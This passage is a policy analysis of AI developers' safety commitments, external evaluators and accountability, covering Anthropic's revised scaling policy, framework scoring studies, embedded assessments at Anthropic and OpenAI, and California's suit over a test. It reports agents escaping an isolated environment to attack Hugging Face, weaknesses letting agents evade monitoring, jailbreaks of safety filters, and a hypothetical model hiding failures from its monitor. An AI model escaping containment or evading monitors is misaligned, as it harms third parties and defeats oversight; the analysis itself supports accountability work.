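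He describes the first goal as creating a forcing function. A company that has publicly called a model unsafe without a certain safeguard will look bad if the safeguard isn't ready, so the company will work hard to finish it. This can work even if the company could break the promise. He also hoped that governments would turn common practices into rules, and that companies would come to agree on which capabilities were dangerous. He never counted on a company pausing while its rivals carried on.

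His best example of success concerns jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give answers its developer has tried to block. He believes that without something very like the policy, Anthropic's models would be less resistant to jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that block such requests, largely because of the policy. But the filters also had to run cheaply inside Anthropic's products and on its partners' platforms. Someone had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. This work involved busy people in many departments, with different managers and different ideas of what was dangerous. They all knew from the policy that the company wanted the work done, and the officer in charge of the policy met with them regularly.

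This is plausible, but it is one insider's estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and Karnofsky isn't sure that the goal deserved so much effort. People commenting on his post also disagreed about how well the safeguards work. One argued that about ten hours of effort would defeat any model's safeguards. Another replied that a well-known example involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic had left outside the scope of these safeguards. A member of the team behind that example then said that getting past the biological filters took roughly 40 hours, and that the weakness was fixed after the team reported it. That much work would inconvenience a curious amateur, but probably not someone prepared to spend months on a weapon.

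The effect on security was more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to put more work into protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. Karnofsky worries that this may have drawn effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard covered theft by a technically skilled employee with authorised access to the weights. A team told only that its monitor must be "secure" could have the same disagreement.

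Expecting to have to explain a decision later also seems to have affected smaller choices. When Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards, it wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed it met the standard. Since then, when staff have discussed exempting a customer from the filters or changing how the filters work, someone has often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. Anthropic can still make the change, and nobody would be fined for it. But staff know before they decide that they will have to justify the decision, and in the psychological experiments accountability helped most when people knew about it beforehand. The effect probably doesn't extend to safeguards that the report leaves out, since the company could drop those without explaining why.

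The policy also made it harder to be honest about risk. People generally understood the levels above ASL-3 to require protection against government-backed hackers. Anthropic couldn't have achieved that quickly, so finding that a model had crossed the threshold could have meant a pause, perhaps of several years. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards would be strong enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, though an outsider would have trouble checking.

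Suppose a test leaves a 30% chance that a model is over the threshold. A company can afford to be cautious if reporting that result costs $20 million in extra safeguards, but if it costs $5 billion in lost sales, everyone involved in the decision has a reason to look for a flaw in the test. A lower cost may be part of why Anthropic could activate ASL-3 while it was still unsure about the danger. The auditors in Gujarat misreported their readings for fear of losing a client, and a company that tests its own model stands to lose far more than that.

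### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Karnofsky's main reason is that the goals had become impossible. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He cites a paper by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable governments as "currently not possible". Staff could gamble on long shots or improve security a little at a time, but neither had the urgency of the work on ASL-3. He now thinks a forcing function works best when the goal is ambitious but achievable. He says he would run five kilometres faster if he were trying to beat his personal record than if he were trying to beat the world record.

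Karnofsky also thinks a pause by one company would do little good, because some companies not far behind Anthropic would see it as an opportunity. A pause might not alarm governments either, because there could be a long period when nobody can show that a model is safe or convince others that it's dangerous. A company that stopped work during that period would seem to be raising a false alarm. Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone might someday be right, but he doubts that anyone can define the circumstances well enough in advance to promise it.

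Under the new arrangement, missing a goal on the roadmap would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count against people in performance reviews. Karnofsky concedes that this is a weaker threat than having to stop training new models, but he hopes that more realistic goals will make up for it.

The strongest objection is that Anthropic removed the promise before it could bind the company, so it was never a commitment. One commenter on Karnofsky's post argues that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. They compare this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy under a clause that allows it to, and shares the messages a week later.

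People had also made plans based on the promise. The same commenter reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. People working on AI safety were told that Anthropic would protect its weights from foreign governments or pause, and the commenter believes that some of them based their own strategies on this. They relied on a promised delay, much as the hospital chain relied on a promised release when it redesigned its booking system.

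Karnofsky replies that the policy always let Anthropic revise it, and specifically mentioned revising it if other developers didn't make similar promises. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for making it seem more binding. But he denies that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, because this revision took about a year of hard work. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who defended the policy in the past, answers in the comments that he always expected such policies to work by becoming regulation, which he now considers extremely unlikely.

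Anthropic did apply the ASL-3 safeguards when it could no longer rule out the risk, so calling its old policy "never a commitment" goes a little too far. A promise is also harder to break if removing it takes a determined insider a year rather than an afternoon. In Bryan and colleagues' terms, the policy was a soft commitment device, because breaking it would cause embarrassment but not a fixed loss. That was apparently enough to make staff finish the filters, but outsiders who needed to know whether Anthropic would pause would have been wrong to rely on it.

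GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't keep. But it worries that other companies will use Anthropic's revision of its safety framework as an excuse to weaken their own.

### Exceptions for competitors

Anthropic could have kept its old policy and later used an escape clause. Karnofsky quotes a demanding one that METR suggested in 2023. It would let a developer continue despite its own policy if the developer believed that other companies' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. That disclosure would deter a company from using the clause casually, much as a penalty for abandoning a commitment does.

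Karnofsky preferred to rewrite the policy first. He expected that invoking the clause would alarm nobody and would teach other developers to drop their commitments once they became inconvenient. He also didn't want staff to work from two incompatible plans. Still, by changing the policy early, Anthropic avoided having to make METR's announcement. Version 3.0 keeps part of the requirement. If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, it has to explain in a risk report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

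OpenAI and Google DeepMind also take competitors into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical", and OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind can consider marginal risk relative to competitors in its deployment decisions, meaning the extra danger that one more model adds to what is already there. Zhu found this provision in version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework but not in version 2.0.

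Stelling, Murray and colleagues point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework had a similar clause, which said Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards.

| Policy | What competitors have done | What the developer may then do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's suggestion (2023) | Created unacceptable risk, with other remedies exhausted | Continue, after announcing that its work is no longer safe |
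| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Caught up enough that Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | Stop delaying |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Adjust its safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Already created similar risks | Take this into account when deciding on deployment |

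An outsider could check OpenAI's condition more easily than DeepMind's, because OpenAI's depends on a rival's release, which is public, while DeepMind's comparison of marginal risk isn't tied to any particular event. Deciding whether the rival's model is High, or whether its safeguards are comparable, would still take judgment. Anthropic's current condition depends on what Anthropic believes about its own lead.

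These exceptions make some sense, because a safeguard may do less good once a rival has released a similar model without one. But suppose five companies have similar models and all have a clause like this. After one releases its model without a safeguard, each of the others can truthfully claim that its own release adds little danger, so one careless company can lower the standard for everyone. Stelling and colleagues also warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

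### How firm the promises are

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of the frameworks against 65 criteria to find out what they commit companies to. The criteria draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, if it didn't mention the criterion, to 100%, and "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

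The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard that AI companies have had little time to meet. But even a framework that combined the best-scoring parts of all the existing ones would get only 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, while ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on setting out how they decide whether to go ahead.

The best score for promising to stop development if safeguards fall short was 50%. OpenAI promised to halt further development at its Critical level but didn't mention withdrawing a model already in use. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". It would be hard to prove that xAI had broken that promise, since the company could always say the risk was justified.

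The researchers assessed what the companies wrote, not how good their safeguards were or whether they kept their commitments. A company with careful staff and a vague document would score badly. The scoring also required judgment, although the researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores. The researchers work at or with SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its framework, so they don't show whether version 3.0 is better or worse.

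Firm promises are less useful if a company can soften them without readers noticing. Zhu traced 710 instances of commitments across twelve revisions of seven companies' frameworks. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, threshold or consequence. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

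Eight of the revisions came with such an account. On a strict reading, 64% of their material changes were silent, meaning that the account didn't identify both the change and its direction. On a lenient reading, which required the account only to name the general type of commitment, 30% were silent. The difference comes from changes that the company mentioned only vaguely. If the AI team cut the number of attempts from 200 to 50 and announced only that it had "updated the testing requirements", the change would be silent on the strict reading but not on the lenient one.

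Some of the changes made it harder to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind had described one dangerous capability as speeding up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The next version of its framework compared progress with "historical rates" and gave no number. The company said it had "sharpened" its definitions. xAI had required its models to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK. It later replaced this limit with a general requirement that the risk be acceptable, and published no account of the change.

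Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. Including the 173 new commitments as changes lowers that share to about 48%. Whether the frameworks got weaker overall therefore depends on how much the new commitments constrain developers. Meta added 57 of them in one revision, but many commitments that are easy to keep could constrain a developer less than one firm threshold.

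Zhu also found that companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%, too close to suggest a real difference. Companies seem to have mentioned the general subject about equally often but described weakenings more vaguely. This doesn't prove that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write these accounts may simply be keener to describe what they have added.

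AI models did much of the coding, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. The models were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, whose own policy was among those coded. The models agreed well on which changes were material but much less on whether a company had announced a change or only hinted at it. Re-examining the disputed cases cut the lenient figure from 53% to 30% but the strict one only from 67% to 64%, so the strict figure is safer to use. Zhu had no comparable figures from other industries, so we can't tell whether AI companies are unusually quiet about their revisions.

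A marked-up copy of the text solves much of the problem, and Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions. (Zhu writes seven, but the study lists nine versions, which means eight revisions.) Anthropic did not publish one for the move to version 3.0. It explained at length why it was dropping the pause, but on the strict reading it did not mention 58 of the 86 material changes in that revision. For instance, it did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

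### Whether companies keep them

Some companies have broken their promises. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, although it had committed to sharing the results of its evaluations. Stelling and colleagues add that the model exceeded thresholds for hacking ability in a draft of xAI's framework. The final version, published in August, left them out. Dropping draft thresholds didn't break a formal commitment, but a threshold does little good if the company removes it after a model has crossed it.

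In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed sixteen companies that had signed eight commitments between July 2023 and July 2024, on matters such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting weights and reporting limitations. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13%.

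A low score doesn't necessarily mean a company broke its promise. The researchers gave no credit for anything done privately, and most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence. Weight security scored worst, but companies have good reasons not to disclose their security measures. The paper gives two averages for it, 17% and 23%, because the text lists Palantir among the companies scoring zero, while the table of scores gives it full marks.

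High scores can mislead too. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, but half of the companies got the points automatically because they didn't make models that produced either. Other promises, such as to "empower" safety teams and protect children, were too vague to test properly. Two scorers working separately disagreed on about a quarter of their initial scores.

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. The early signers may have tried harder, or they may have signed first because they were already doing more of what the White House wanted. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, after it had signed, so they can't tell whether the promises changed anything. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they did differently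 because of it. Companies would be tempted to credit the promise for work they had already planned, so it would help if they also gave an outsider a dated copy of their plans before signing.

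## Outside graders and evaluators of AI developers

Unlike Wang and colleagues, a group of researchers based mainly at Stanford University has repeatedly graded AI developers since 2023 on how much they disclose. A company that expects another grade has a reason to disclose more, and its later scores give some idea of whether it did.

### Grades for disclosure

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), the first in a series, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions worth a point each. A foundation model is a large model, such as GPT-4, that people can adapt to many uses. About a third of the questions concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, and the rest concern the model itself and how people use it after release. Developers earn points for disclosing information, whether or not it is flattering, so one that published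 poor test results could outscore one that kept good results private.

In October 2023 the researchers scored ten developers using public information, then let the companies dispute their scores. The average score was 37. In May 2024 they put the same 100 questions to 14 developers, and the average was 58. Eight developers appear in both editions.

| Developer | October 2023 | May 2024 | Change |
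|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | +50 |
| Hugging Face and partners | 53 | 85 | +32 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | +29 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | +15 |
| Stability AI | 47 | 58 | +11 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | +7 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | +6 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | +1 |

All eight improved, by 19 points on average, so the rise doesn't come from adding companies that were more open. But in 2023 the researchers searched for the information themselves, while in 2024 each developer submitted a report that addressed every question. On average, developers disclosed something new on 16.6 of the 100 questions. Without those disclosures, the 2024 average would have been about 41, slightly above the 2023 figure.

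Companies therefore became more open mostly when somebody asked them directly and a published score depended on the answer. The public learned things it hadn't known, but an employee can spend an afternoon writing down how much computing power a model used, and nobody has to build anything. The researchers also had no comparison group of ungraded developers, and governments were drafting transparency rules at the same time, so the index may not have caused all of the increase in openness.

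The 2025 edition is much harder to compare with the others because the researchers revised the questions, adding some on how companies acquire data and monitor use, and graded several companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek. The average score fell to 40, about where it was in 2023, but a developer that disclosed exactly as much as before could have lost points under the revised questions. The researchers think transparency has declined, and they may be right, but the lower average alone can't establish it. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, which is hard to attribute to a change in the questions.

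Most of the largest developers scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one. If so, the reputational loss in the rule for when a developer takes a precaution applies mainly to the lowest scorer, and a company can avoid it by scoring slightly above xAI's 14.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of independent experts gives companies letter grades for safety as well as disclosure. In December 2024 Anthropic had the best grade, a C, and OpenAI had a D+. In July 2025 Anthropic had a C+ and OpenAI had a C. The panel and the indicators had changed in between, so these small rises could come from changes in the grading. Little evidence suggests that either index has led a company to build a safeguard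 it wasn't already planning. A developer that wants a better grade quickly can publish a missing policy in a week, while building a new monitor would take much longer.

### Testing around release

An evaluator who tests a model doesn't have to rely on what its developer has published. The Future of Life Institute (2025) also sends companies a survey. In its response, OpenAI said it had given early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for launch to the American and British government institutes and to independent groups, including METR and Apollo Research, for testing.

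In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI described what the British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found. CAISI discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker could have combined them with a trick that misleads the agent to take over the user's session. CAISI's attack worked about half the time. OpenAI reports that it fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had seen the product early but found these flaws after the release, so the fix came too late to protect the first users.

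The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. It also worked with the American institute on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that Karnofsky credits to Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that one of the institutes' attacks led it to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing a single weakness.

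These are real engineering changes, though the evidence comes from companies that can choose which fixes to publicise. The companies also made these changes in response to what the institutes found. A company that expects government testers may fix other flaws before they arrive, and the testers would then have nothing to report. California's randomised safety inspections had the same limitation.

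OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company revised a safety test after outside review, before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models. Once the weights were public, anyone could retrain the models for harmful purposes. To see how much harm was possible, OpenAI's staff planned to retrain the models to be as dangerous as they could make them. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked reviewers to criticise the method over several weeks. It then changed the procedure, listed the recommendations it had adopted and gave its reasons for rejecting the others. Readers can see from the list what the reviewers achieved, which is rarely possible when a company describes a safeguard only after finishing it.

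The contracts that OpenAI published with this account gave it a great deal of control over what assessors could disclose. Assessors needed its written approval before publishing, and had to keep confidential both the contract terms and anything they learned from an unreleased model. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It also offers to pay its assessors regardless of their results, though some decline payment.

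### Why the final version is too late

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test couldn't have caught the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Companies use their models internally long before they release them, and a model can do serious damage in that time. A final test also leaves out much of the company around the model, such as whether the monitor covers every internal use and how staff respond to its alerts. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

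By the time the final version exists, fixing the training is also more expensive. Suppose an assessor discovers in June that the model has learned to hide its failed attempts from the monitor. Changing the training method in March would have cost $2 million, but repeating the training run in June would cost $60 million. With the $40 million threshold from the earlier example, the developer would have paid for the fix in March but won't in June, and will probably add a filter and release the model instead.

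Expecting the June test could still have improved the training in March if the team had known roughly what the assessor would look for and believed that a bad result would delay the release. An assessor who is already there in March can ask about the training method while it is still easy to change, even if the team hasn't anticipated her concerns.

### The pledges of September 2026

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access to unreleased models, internal records and staff. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. Thezvi recounts that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

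Apollo Research, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), welcomed the pledges but warned that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings don't much influence companies' decisions. It proposed that evaluators try to confirm or disprove specific safety claims. For example, a team might claim that its monitor catches 95% of attempts to reach an outside server. An evaluator could disprove that much more easily than a claim that the model is "safe".

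On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. In *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, ITPro quotes OpenAI's statement that its new assessments support its commitments under the Accord, and takes this as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. thezvi gives OpenAI more credit, on the grounds that nobody was forcing it. He also notes that OpenAI mentioned the Accord but not Altman's promise, and reads the omission as a retreat.

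Altman had promised a level of access, while the Accord, as OpenAI describes it, requires independent assessment of its safety controls. A company could satisfy the Accord with an assessor who sees only a few selected documents.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR had begun working inside Anthropic before the pledges. From 12 August to 29 October, a small team studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave the team data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports roughly 15 interviews and says METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or the unreleased models.

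METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and that AI assistance probably caused most of the acceleration. The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence about the company as a whole.

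The access let METR include models that an evaluator who had to wait for the public release would have missed. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate on Anthropic's own index was 1.9, and Infobae explains that it was higher because METR included models the company hadn't released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

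The public saw much less than METR did. According to the opening note of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. Disclosing the redactions this way is far better than staying silent about them, but readers who doubt METR's conclusions can't check them.

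Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted this criticism. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. The argument is reasonable but also convenient, because the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead and spare it awkward questions. METR saw the originals, so it can say whether a redaction went too far.

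McCandlish also stressed that this project was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had pledged. Those evaluators are six METR researchers who started in October, and Anthropic has less power to redact their findings.

### OpenAI's assessors

From 21 July to 11 August, OpenAI had also let one researcher each from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examine its system for monitoring AI agents. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that someone accompanied them on site and that they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators had no independent right to reveal any redactions.

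OpenAI then reached agreements with four assessors in November. Apollo Research will investigate, among other things, whether models try to undermine the controls on their successors. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine whether OpenAI's own tests can detect problems such as deception. The table compares the terms of these agreements with those of the earlier arrangements.

| Arrangement | What evaluators can see, and whom they can ask | People and time | What they can publish |
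|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Internal code and documents; some technical staff | Two researchers, three weeks | A broad summary; OpenAI can redact it, and they can't independently disclose the redactions |
| METR at Anthropic (research speed) | Internal data, including results from unreleased models; about 15 interviews | A small team, 11 weeks | A full report; Anthropic can redact anything non-public, and METR can disclose that it did |
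| METR at Anthropic (embedded) | About the same as Anthropic's own risk staff | Six researchers, starting in October | Their findings; Anthropic can redact only narrow categories fixed beforehand |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; staff whom OpenAI has approved | Six people, four months | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, and Apollo can explain the effect |
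| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, at least one internal; selected tests and records; staff whom OpenAI has approved | A team that OpenAI approves, six weeks | A report on released models only; OpenAI can ask to redact non-public information |

METR's new agreement with OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks and its developer rewards the desired results. Under the terms, which thezvi quotes, METR can test intermediate versions of the model and read records of its behaviour to look for failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

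Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI monitor training and find the causes of bad behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but a contractor who helps to fix the training isn't in the best position to judge it afterwards.

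Neither METR nor Transluce takes payment for this work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* mentions that companies give METR access and free use of their models. OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing costs and provide devices and desks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Working unpaid removes one of the pressures on the pollution auditors in Gujarat, who depended on the factories for their fees. But an unpaid evaluator still needs the company to let it back in. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment with deeper access, and the details aren't final. Nothing suggests that this will soften its report, though it would be better if someone other than OpenAI made the decision about 2027.

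The people Transluce sends also need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Any company with valuable secrets would want some screening. It would be worrying if OpenAI also rejected people for criticising it, and requiring it to give the assessor its reasons would help to prevent that.

### Whether the access is like an employee's

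Transluce warns readers that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and other researchers have complained about limited access across the whole programme. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She says employees are useful because "they help you find your blind spots".

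OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI can withhold material when sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose its intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unflattering.

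What an employee says in an interview is also hard to publish. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the monitor was off for a week in October. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it another way, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing but might not know that it concerned the monitor. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential.

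Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. The article also notes that OpenAI admits METR's assessment will be less expansive than the one METR proposed in October. In that proposal, METR asked for roughly the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying the same questions would have.

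OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet. Its spokesperson told NPR that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that they can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools. The Straits Times reports that AI companies also worry evaluators could take secrets to a rival.

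The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with a pilot, but it doesn't explain all of the limits. METR had already specified what it would need, and by then Anthropic had given METR's researchers much the same access as its own risk staff. The danger of leaks is a better reason for the limits, but OpenAI could let an evaluator read internal messages on a device that stays in the building, as METR and Redwood's researchers did with code in the summer.

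Narrow access also weakens the incentive to build safeguards. Suppose evidence of a lapse is equally likely to be in any of ten places and the company lets the assessor search only four. With the earlier figures, her chance of finding it drops from 50% to 20%, and the threshold for building the monitor drops from $40 million to $16 million. The threshold could drop further if the team knows which four places she will search, because it can then tidy those and leave the rest, as officials in Java seem to have done.

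More access doesn't help evaluators who have no time to use it. After the attack on Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Six people from Apollo who stay for four months will probably understand the company better than the three researchers did, even with fewer people to interview.

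### What staff are willing to say

Interviews work only if employees feel safe answering honestly. In October 2026, Koch (2026) argued in the Fortune opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that a series of dismissals at OpenAI had exposed the risks of self-policing. The article's description says that its writers have worked inside a leading AI lab and help whistleblowers speak out, so they come to the subject with a definite view.

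A company can have ordinary grounds for dismissing someone who has raised safety concerns. Whether these dismissals support Koch's argument depends on what the employees had done and how OpenAI treats similar conduct by others. But employees who suspect that a colleague lost his job for speaking up may keep quiet whatever the real reason was. An engineer who thinks the monitor is weak will be especially careful if OpenAI picked her for the interview and has to confirm her statement before publication.

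An evaluator could reduce this problem by interviewing 30 employees chosen at random and reporting only what several of them said. OpenAI then couldn't easily work out who had complained, partly because some of those interviewed would have no complaints. The anonymous comment forms in Olken's villages likewise helped only when neighbourhood heads didn't choose who got them.

### What the reports have changed so far

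During the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in the company's systems, some of which could have let agents avoid monitoring or get around security limits. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told them it had since patched all the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using, but they haven't verified the fixes. OpenAI was already expanding the monitoring system during their visit, so it might eventually have found some of the problems itself, but it had little reason to leave them unfixed once two outside groups had documented them.

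Other reviews have examined a company's account of its risks. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report. The updated version reflected revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. A better risk report gives later evaluators more information, even if the model doesn't change.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read her colleagues' November assessment, went further and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration"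 seemed to have been crossed.

Anthropic has to decide whether its policy now requires more of it, a question that fixing a bug won't settle. It is making that decision while preparing to sell shares to the public and under pressure from competitors. ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish's promise that the company will publish its own analysis of how fast it is moving and where it stands against the policy, along with new safety and security measures. If Anthropic agrees that it has crossed the threshold, METR's access will have affected the company's decisions as well as the wording of a report. If it disagrees, METR can say publicly whether the disagreement is reasonable, because it has already seen the redacted evidence.

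## Courts and regulators as the later judge

METR can examine only what Anthropic and OpenAI agree to show it. A state attorney general can demand documents that a company would rather keep private, and a judge can order the company to produce them. Both often get involved after something has gone wrong, when the company has already told the public how careful it is.

Suppose the AI team's system card promises that a monitor watches every agent during testing. In June someone switches the monitor off for a week because it slows the tests, and an agent breaks into a hospital's network. A court can compare the system card with the monitor's logs without first working out how much monitoring a sensible developer would do. The team set this standard for itself, perhaps quickly, and may have forgotten it by June.

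### The July attack and the state's case

According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment it thought was isolated. Agents running on the models found a way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. They got into its servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

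Attorney General Rob Bonta's first claim against OpenAI is based on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state has to prove only that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. His second claim is public nuisance, for which the court has to weigh the harm to the community against the usefulness of OpenAI's conduct.

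The first claim depends heavily on what OpenAI had told people. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta contrasts the company's assurances with his account of the tests.

| What OpenAI told the public, according to Bonta | What he alleges |
|---|---|
| It tested models in secure environments that would stop them from breaking out | Agents got out, reached the internet and attacked another company |
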